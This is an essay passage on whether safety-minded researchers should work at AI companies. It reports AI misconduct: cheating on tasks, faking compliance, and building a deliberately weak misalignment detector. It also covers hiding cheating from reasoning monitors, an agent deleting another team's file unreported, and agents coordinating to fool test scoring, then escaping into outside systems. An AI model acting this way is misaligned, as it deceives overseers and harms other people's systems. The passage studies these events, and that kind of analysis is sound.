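Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic published in 2025, has a shorter record. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment behind it. Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it began to consider harmful goals and to fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Ordinary RLHF fixed its behavior in conversation but not in programming.

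The researchers then changed the instructions that the model saw during training. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misbehavior worse, while telling the model that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. They think a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with being deceptive in general. Anthropic says it already uses this technique. It is hard to tell whether other developers do, because a sentence in a training prompt isn't visible in the finished model.

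These examples probably make alignment research look more influential than it is. RLHF made products easier to sell, and constitutional AI made training cheaper, so developers had commercial reasons to copy both. A method that only prevents rare disasters may spread more slowly. Even a two-year delay could be too long now. A careless developer that took two years to adopt a method published today would start using it at the end of 2028, by which time forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to already be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

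### Google's accidental experiment

Developers can also learn from one another's mistakes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. One tempting mistake is to penalize the model whenever the monitor finds them.

In March 2025, OpenAI warned against penalizing models for the thoughts in their reasoning. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, OpenAI researchers gave an unreleased model coding tasks and had GPT-4o read its reasoning, which sometimes contained explicit plans to cheat ("Let's hack"). When they penalized such thoughts, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

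Google has since reported the same effect from a mistake of its own. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking fell by 61 percent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't exposed to the penalty, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

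Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who relied only on the model's reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

The run was small and Google didn't use it in any product, so the mistake did the company little harm. The same mistake in a flagship model could have done far more, and other developers can now learn to avoid it without making it themselves. Google says in its report that it avoids training against its monitors, and it urges the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent too.

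But OpenAI's warning against penalizing a model's reasoning had probably been public for some time when Google accidentally applied such a penalty. An engineer can know that these penalties are harmful without knowing that the code is applying one. Someone has to check for the error, which requires access to the training system as well as the paper.

Avoiding the penalty doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help it evade a monitor, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Mowshowitz, summarizes Google's findings that the newer model, Argon, can often get past a monitor when it has a reason to, but that its performance suffers on hard tasks.

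### How much finished models differ

If alignment work changes finished systems, models that received different amounts or kinds of it should behave differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing tests of this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when run as agents.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, a user asked for more free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. A model's score is the share of runs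 in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

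An agent that meets 50 chances to cheat in a day would cheat once every two or three days at Astra's rate, twice a day at Fable's and about 25 times a day at Grok's. The exact order at the top is uncertain because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but a margin of that size could not explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok.

How much a company's staff care about safety can't fully explain the results in the table, because Google's own models differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Even Neon and Hydrogen, whose reports Gray Swan dates six days apart, differ by more than a factor of two. The models may have had different training tasks, received more or less work on their faults, or differed in how well they understand what a user wants.

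DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 provide a closer comparison because DeepSeek made both from the same base model within about a month, with nearly the same staff. It trained R1-Zero almost entirely by rewarding correct answers, without the usual examples of good behavior, while V3 had more conventional training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, including these two, on tasks that they could shortcut by skipping a check, guessing the answer from stray information or tampering with the code that evaluates them. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 percent of cases and V3 in 0.6 percent, according to Blockchain.News' *Reinforcement Learning Drives Cheating 23x, Benchmark Finds*.

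Britain's AI Security Institute came to a similar conclusion in July after testing five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with fixed rules. All five broke the rules, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of attempts. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) quotes the institute's view that cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is. This supports premise 2 but leaves premise 3 open, because a different team might have used the same techniques.

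CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is an independent check on Gray Swan's ranking. It has ten kinds of task, in areas such as mathematics, programming and office work, and each contains bait, such as a finished solution that the model could copy. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) explains that the instructions don't expressly forbid using the bait, which may be why CheatBench's rates are so much higher than Gray Swan's. In one case, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that it would be wrong to look, and then opened the file.

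In September, CheatBench rates ranged from 48.2 percent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 percent for Grok 4.6. Later results in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* were 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 percent for Grok. In both comparisons, Opus 5.5 cheats rarely and Grok cheats often. The results for OpenAI differ, perhaps because Gray Swan tested a newer version of Astra.

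A model's average cheating rate can also hide large differences between tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 percent of some game-related tasks and in all the knowledge-work scenarios. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model does well on other alignment properties. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Each developer seems to have fixed the problems it worked on hardest.

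### What keeps a method from spreading

When a model cheats far more than its rivals, its developer may not know how to fix it, may find the fix too expensive, may have nobody who can carry it out, or may not care enough. Whether a new alignment researcher would help depends on which of these is true.

Employees and outsiders disagree more about secrecy than about any other obstacle. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, but Mowshowitz complains that it describes the safeguards only vaguely to protect trade secrets. A rival can learn from it that the safeguards work, but not how to build them. Gray Swan (2026) notes that much of the leading developers' test data also stays private. The company sells private evaluations to those developers and says it pays for its public ones itself.

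*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. That is about 31 a year for three companies that already employed thousands of people. The count doesn't include research the companies kept to themselves. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about matters such as training, computing power and risks. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of that drop may reflect tougher questions.

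Some secrecy is useful. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and a public description of a monitor could help an attacker get around it. Rivals can share tests without revealing how they train their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results.

Alignment methods vary enormously in how much effort they take. Inoculation prompting takes a change of wording, while Meta needed more than a million human judgments for Llama 2. Often the biggest drawback is delay. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards results, after reviewing what its models were learning from their training data. A company that believes it is a few months ahead of its rivals gives up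 part of that lead when it pauses like this.

Customers can sometimes get an improvement more easily by instructing the agent themselves. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can be effective. But a customer who hires an agent because she can't check the work herself won't easily find out whether the instruction helped.

A shortage of skilled people matters most when the obvious remedy backfires. An engineer who catches a model cheating might add a stern warning to its training prompt, but in Anthropic's experiment this increased deception. She might instead penalize the dishonest reasoning, but at OpenAI and Google this made the cheating harder to see. If she then tested the model only in conversation, it could pass while still sabotaging code. Reading the right papers could help her avoid all three mistakes, but she would have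 to know they exist and recognize that they apply to her problem.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer lacks skill or motivation. Grok's score fits either explanation, since rivals had already shown that far lower rates were possible. Even a developer with many specialists may promise little in public. In November, Cheng noticed that Anthropic's published roadmap of safety goals had no goal for alignment.

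Before accepting an alignment job, a candidate can investigate whether the research is likely to affect what the company releases. She can ask which known fault last delayed a release, who had the authority to delay it, and how long the delay lasted. If nobody can name such a fault, the company probably has a problem that her expertise won't solve.

### Whether outsiders' papers would be enough

In the online debate over jobs at AI companies, one commenter argued that if every cautious researcher worked at a university or nonprofit and published everything, their work would be wasted unless alignment researchers inside the companies took it up. The original poster replied that the companies' other engineers could probably use a complete alignment manual if outsiders wrote one.

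DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI supports the author's argument, because DeepSeek learned a rival's method from a public paper without employing any of its inventors. Meta is less known for alignment research than OpenAI, yet its model came second on CheatBench. Publication seems to be enough for other developers to adopt methods that are easy to describe and bring benefits that cover their cost, though adoption may take a year or two.

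But nobody has written a complete manual for aligning a model. Existing methods fail in different ways on different models, and a team has to identify the failure during training. Google's stray penalty is typical. An outside researcher could explain what such a penalty does, but could hardly have found it without seeing the training code. Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute can measure a model's cheating, but the developer has to trace the cause.

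If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders with enough computing power can retrain it and publish a better-behaved version, though users would still have to choose that version. There is plenty to improve, since the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs. A developer of closed models can give outside evaluators access without hiring them, but the company decides how much they see. Anthropic, for example, planned to bring METR inside the company to review several incidents in which Anthropic's models had attacked real systems during tests.

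A rough calculation shows how much depends on permission to publish. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 30 percent chance of adopting a useful method that someone publishes. An outsider's method then reaches 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 developers on average. An employee has an 80 percent chance of getting the same method into her own company's models. If the company publishes it, the average is 0.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.0, and if not, only 0.8. With a chance q of publication, she reaches more developers than the outsider when

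0.8 + 1.2 × q > 1.5

or when q is above about 58 percent. A researcher at a secretive company may therefore have less influence on the industry than she would at a university, even though she can see it directly in her employer's product.

The average treats all developers alike. If the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is, as with a weakest-link good, the relevant figure is the chance that a researcher's work reaches that developer. That chance is 30 percent for the outsider and zero for an employee of a different, secretive company. For an employee of the careless company it may be 80 percent, or close to zero if the managers ignore her. These figures are invented, but they show why there is no general answer to whether research is more likely to reach the systems that matter from inside or outside a company.

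### Would the models have been worse?

None of this shows that any particular person was needed. The comparisons between models show the effects of training, but someone else might have done the same training. The spread of RLHF is slightly better evidence, because companies that employed its inventors adopted the method soonest, though Meta and Alibaba eventually adopted it too. An expert who brings a method into use a year earlier has contributed only the value of having it for that extra year.

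OpenAI's recent results suggest that a company can lose cautious specialists without its models getting worse. It lost the leaders of its Superalignment team and many other safety researchers in 2024. In November 2026, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's newest models cheated less than any others it tested. OpenAI still had alignment researchers, could hire more, and could read what its former employees published at Anthropic.

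The departures may still have done harm, since OpenAI's models might have improved sooner if those researchers had stayed. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 of the company's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scoring of a security test, and that some escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The low cheating rates came four months later. The embarrassment may have given OpenAI's managers a stronger reason to fix the problem than their own researchers could. If so, the company had lacked will more than talent. Cheating on ordinary tasks is also only one alignment property, and among the easiest to measure. A model that hid its aims well enough could also get a good score, and detecting it might take the kind of specialist who left.

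## What happened when people refused

The effects of some other refusals are easier to trace than those of the OpenAI departures. In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and three researchers left frontier developers over the dangers of AI. In 2018, Google gave up a military contract after employees protested, and in 2006 two doctors withdrew from an execution in California. The argument for taking part implies that the work went ahead anyway in each case, with weaker safeguards. It also matters who took over and whether the refusal had other effects.

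### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military's terms of use were looser than the public's, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to respect these limits because it could not see how the military used Claude or technically enforce the limits.

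That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defense.

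Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle and argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

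Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude for every use except the ones it had refused, and it promised to help another company take over if the Pentagon preferred one. President Trump nevertheless ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth applied the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

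The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a report of an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's company, from February 23, three days before Amodei's refusal. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the supply-chain label. Google followed in late April, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

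Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders had argued in March, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, that Anthropic would be easy to replace. They pointed out that users prefer the best company's models to the tenth-best company's only about six times out of ten. The Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it could run without any company's cooperation.

Moving the work took much longer than signing the contracts. The Pentagon was still using Claude in late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the military was deploying versions of frontier models tuned for its own use. According to Outlook Business, a government lawyer gave September 30 as the date for finishing the switch,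 about seven months after the order to stop. Because Anthropic was willing to help with the handover, the armed forces didn't have to do without AI in the meantime.

### The terms the replacements accepted

OpenAI published part of its contract and claimed the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The Pentagon and Google didn't publish their contract, but reporters and legal experts have described its main terms.

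| | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic cannot monitor use or change a model after delivery |
| OpenAI, from March 2 | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters |
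| Google | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust its filters at the government's request |

OpenAI's contract restricts weapons less than Anthropic's limits do. It allows all lawful purposes and prohibits autonomous control only where another rule already requires human control. Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is open to interpretation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), the Pentagon had also offered Anthropic some of the wording it wanted. Anthropic declined because it feared that the Pentagon could set the limits aside when it saw a need.

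But OpenAI has more control over what the military does with its models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them on a drone, and that cleared OpenAI staff will be involved. The company can also update its filters and check for itself whether the Pentagon has violated the agreement's limits. Anthropic had a stricter promise from the Pentagon but no way to check whether the Pentagon kept it. Whether OpenAI's safeguards are weaker overall depends on whether its filters catch uses that its contract allows, and nobody outside the company has tested the filters.

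Google's terms are harder to defend. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts describe the agreement's limits on surveillance and weapons as unenforceable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. He also read Google's agreement as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

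Anthropic's refusal may have improved OpenAI's terms. The version OpenAI published on February 28 ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Customers then boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On March 2, OpenAI added the prohibition on deliberate surveillance with purchased data, a practice Amodei had complained about four days earlier. The dispute probably contributed to this change.

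OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the improved terms to every company, but Google accepted weaker ones two months later. One researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it. Less public anger may have meant less pressure for better terms. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed the text of the May agreements, saying only that they permit "lawful operational use", so outsiders can't tell whether the other companies got OpenAI's terms, Google's or something else.

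### A dispute over use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use finished models. Nobody at Anthropic stopped doing alignment research, and the replacement suppliers' models would have existed even if Anthropic had signed. The case is therefore good evidence that a refused customer will find another supplier (premise 1, applied to customers), but it is little evidence about whether AI becomes less well aligned when alignment researchers refuse to work on it.

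The refusal could still affect how well aligned the military's AI is, because the Pentagon now uses different models. If the military versions cheat about as often as the commercial ones that Gray Swan tested, offices that switched from Claude to OpenAI's Astra are no worse off in this respect, but those that switched to Grok got a much less trustworthy assistant. There is no public information on which switch was more common.

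The case also shows an ambiguity in saying that an aligned system does what its designers or users intend, because Anthropic, the designer, and the Pentagon, the user, intended different things. A version of Claude that declined to help with mass surveillance would be well aligned from Anthropic's point of view and defective from Hegseth's.

### The courts

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. She thought officials' behavior was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. The day after he made the designation formal, a senior Pentagon official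 wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

Lin struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors, and the designation made under the first law. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory would not have won back the contract. It would only have protected Anthropic from punishment beyond losing that customer.

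On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two cases involve different legal definitions of a supply-chain risk: the law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Claude from the rest of the government.

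The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect alignment work more than the lost contract does. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. If that reasoning stands, a company that trains its models to refuse certain tasks risks losing military business. Companies that want that business then have a reason to train fewer refusals into the models they sell to the armed forces.

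On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the most any company has raised in a listing. Its refusal may also have attracted some customers, as Schneier and Sanders expected. But a smaller company with the Pentagon as its main customer might not have survived the same treatment.

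### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels all left frontier developers around September 2026 because of the dangers of AI. Coxon was on Anthropic's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His work made models more capable, so the argument for taking part, that refusers leave AI less well aligned, hardly applies to him. At most, Anthropic lost a worried person among those who build its models. Chughtai and Engels worked on safety at Google DeepMind, so the argument does apply to their departures.

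Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined the AI evaluator METR. He plans to study how misalignment arises during training and to test whether existing precautions are adequate, according to The Free Press Journal. Chughtai said his next job would be to help more people work effectively on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Google lost two alignment researchers, but the field kept Engels and may gain others through Chughtai. If Google doesn't replace them, DeepMind's technical safety staff, which numbered roughly 30 in 2025, will shrink by about 7 percent.

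There is no sign that the departures slowed anyone's work directly. The week Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. Google and Anthropic haven't said who took over the three researchers' work. It is too early to tell whether their absence has made any model less safe.

The resignations may have mattered more for the publicity they drew. The heads of several frontier developers called for a slowdown soon afterward, but the order of events only partly supports crediting the people who quit.

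| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By mid-June | Anthropic calls for the option to slow or pause frontier development |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of tests and into other organizations' systems |
| July 28 | Employees of frontier developers publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Around late August | Engels leaves Google DeepMind, without a public announcement |
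| September 7 or 8 | Coxon announces his resignation |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and other executives soon agree |
| Shortly afterward | Chughtai and Engels announce that they have left |

(Fortune dates Coxon's post to the Monday of that week and PBS to the Tuesday.)

Chughtai's and Engels's announcements came too late to prompt Amodei's essay. Coxon's came early enough, but so did several other possible causes. Anthropic had publicly raised the idea of slowing down three months before, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported, and the July break-ins had alarmed people throughout the industry. Amodei may have been writing the essay before Coxon resigned. The resignation could have affected when he published it or how many people read it, but the dates alone can't show whether it did.

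Some effects are easier to attribute to Coxon. His post had more than 115 million views by September 9, and two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had only methods that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both men were responding to Coxon, so they probably wouldn't have written this that week if he had stayed silent.

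Giving up his shares in Anthropic may have made Coxon more believable. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of them would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. People sometimes suspect companies of exaggerating the power of their technology to impress investors, but that suspicion is harder to direct at him.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven looked at first like a success for the people who refused. The project used AI to analyze military drone video to help choose targets. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. That June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons.

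The Pentagon carried on without Google. The data-analysis company Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It is much harder to tell whether Palantir was less careful than Google would have been, because the Pentagon doesn't publish enough about the targeting system. Google's protesters mostly objected to any use of AI for targeting, however careful.

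The protest made Google wary of defense contracts for years, but the company removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025. When news of the classified agreement leaked in April 2026, about 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later reached about 1,000. Management went ahead anyway. It may have learned from the 2018 protest how to keep another from succeeding. An engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. Layoffs had also weakened their position.

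In 2026, Google also withdrew from a $100 million military program on drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that it withdrew after an ethics review. Other companies were again available to do the work. xAI was competing, and one team's entry already used OpenAI's models to translate spoken commands into instructions for drones.

### The execution that California called off

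A refusal in California had a much larger effect. In February 2006, the state planned to execute Michael Morales, a convicted murderer, using a barbiturate to make him unconscious, a second drug to paralyze him, and a third to stop his heart. If the barbiturate failed, he could be in agony and unable to move or cry out. In *Morales v. Hickman*, the federal judge Jeremy Fogel ruled that the state could either use barbiturates alone or have a qualified expert make sure that Morales was unconscious.

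The state chose the second option and found two anesthesiologists. They expected to observe, but an appeals court interpreted the order as requiring them to act if Morales woke or seemed to be in pain. They considered that unethical and withdrew hours before the scheduled execution. Like Anthropic, they had been willing to take part on limited terms and refused when asked to do more.

California then proposed to use a barbiturate alone. Fogel agreed on the condition that someone licensed to inject drugs intravenously give it, but the prison couldn't find anyone before the death warrant expired. Later that year, he ruled that the state's way of carrying out lethal injections violated the Constitution. California hasn't executed anyone since January 2006.

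The two doctors were only partly responsible for that. Morales's lawyers had brought the case before the doctors withdrew, and Fogel's later ruling concerned wider failings, such as poor training and record-keeping. Other lawsuits blocked the state's revised procedures, and in 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom suspended executions. But the doctors clearly stopped one execution on the night it was due, which gave the court time to examine the whole system.

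Some doctors in other states had been willing to take part in executions, and the surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed them for *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But California had only hours to find someone who was qualified, licensed and willing.

In Missouri, also in 2006, a federal judge required an anesthesiologist to oversee executions. The state wrote to nearly 300 of them, and none agreed. But in 2007 an appeals court upheld a procedure that didn't require one, so Missouri was able to resume executions in 2009 even though the anesthesiologists hadn't changed their minds.

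### Why some refusals stopped the work

| Refusal | Available substitutes | Legal need for the refuser | Did others refuse too? | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | At least eight companies | None | No major rival | It moved within about seven months |
| Coxon, Chughtai and Engels, 2026 | Other researchers | None | A few | No known interruption |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Palantir | None | Not enough companies | It moved and grew |
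| Anesthesiologists, California | Nobody in time | A court order | Nearly everyone the state could reach | It stopped |
| Anesthesiologists, Missouri | Nobody among nearly 300 | A court order, until 2007 | Everyone the state wrote to | It stopped, then resumed |

The number of substitutes matters because an employer or customer needs only one who says yes. If eight companies could do a job and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. With 300 doctors who each independently have a 99 percent chance of refusing, it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So Missouri's failure to find anyone would have been surprising if each doctor had decided independently. But the doctors shared a reason to refuse, because the American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions.

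AI researchers have no comparable code. Many signed "Pacing the Frontier", but the letter didn't commit them to refuse anything. Some companies claimed to share Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, then signed contracts that guaranteed less. A shared principle works much better when people agree beforehand which jobs or terms they will turn down.

Publicity didn't keep Claude's replacements out of the Pentagon or stop OpenAI from training its next model, but it probably helped get better wording on surveillance from OpenAI, and it made Coxon's warning known to millions of people. A researcher who quietly turns down a place in AICRAFT gets neither benefit. If she wants her refusal to influence the program, she has to explain publicly what is wrong with it and what terms she would accept.

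The court order was the strongest constraint in California. It prevented the state from going ahead with less careful people, which is what those who argue for taking part expect an employer to do. Alignment researchers usually have no such protection. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require any researcher's approval for a release.

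A law could require an independent evaluator to approve a model before release. An evaluator's refusal would then delay the model instead of just removing one cautious person from the process. Developers might look for a more lenient evaluator, so the law would have to specify who qualifies. The requirement would also have to survive lobbying, because a developer whose valuable product was blocked would have a strong reason to seek the requirement's removal, just as Missouri got a court to drop the one it faced.

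## Clean hands: whether consequences settle the matter

People who argue for taking part judge a refusal by its results. Someone who refuses may answer that results aren't all that matters. The commenter in the AICRAFT dispute dismissed this answer in advance by calling refusal a way of feeling morally clean. Philosophers have argued over the same charge since the 1970s, and one of their standard examples is a scientist offered a job in weapons research.

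### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless. If George declines, the job will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because that man's zeal alarms him.

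Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly.

The older chemist makes much the same argument as the people who urge alignment researchers to take part, which is that the work will go on anyway and the replacement would be worse. The main difference is that George would help only by doing harmful work more slowly than the other man, while an alignment researcher is supposed to help by being better at useful work. George is therefore more like an engineer who joins a capabilities team to be its cautious member than like someone who tests models for deception.

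Williams also concedes that philosophers' examples arbitrarily restrict the choices, and that this objection applies especially to George. It applies to many AI jobs too, because a researcher with another offer from a university or an evaluator can turn the job down without leaving her children in need or giving up alignment research.

### What Williams claimed about integrity

Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, which judges acts only by their outcomes. Williams argued that consequentialists must accept negative responsibility, the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this view, if George declines and the other chemist speeds up the research, George is as responsible for the extra progress as if he had made it himself.

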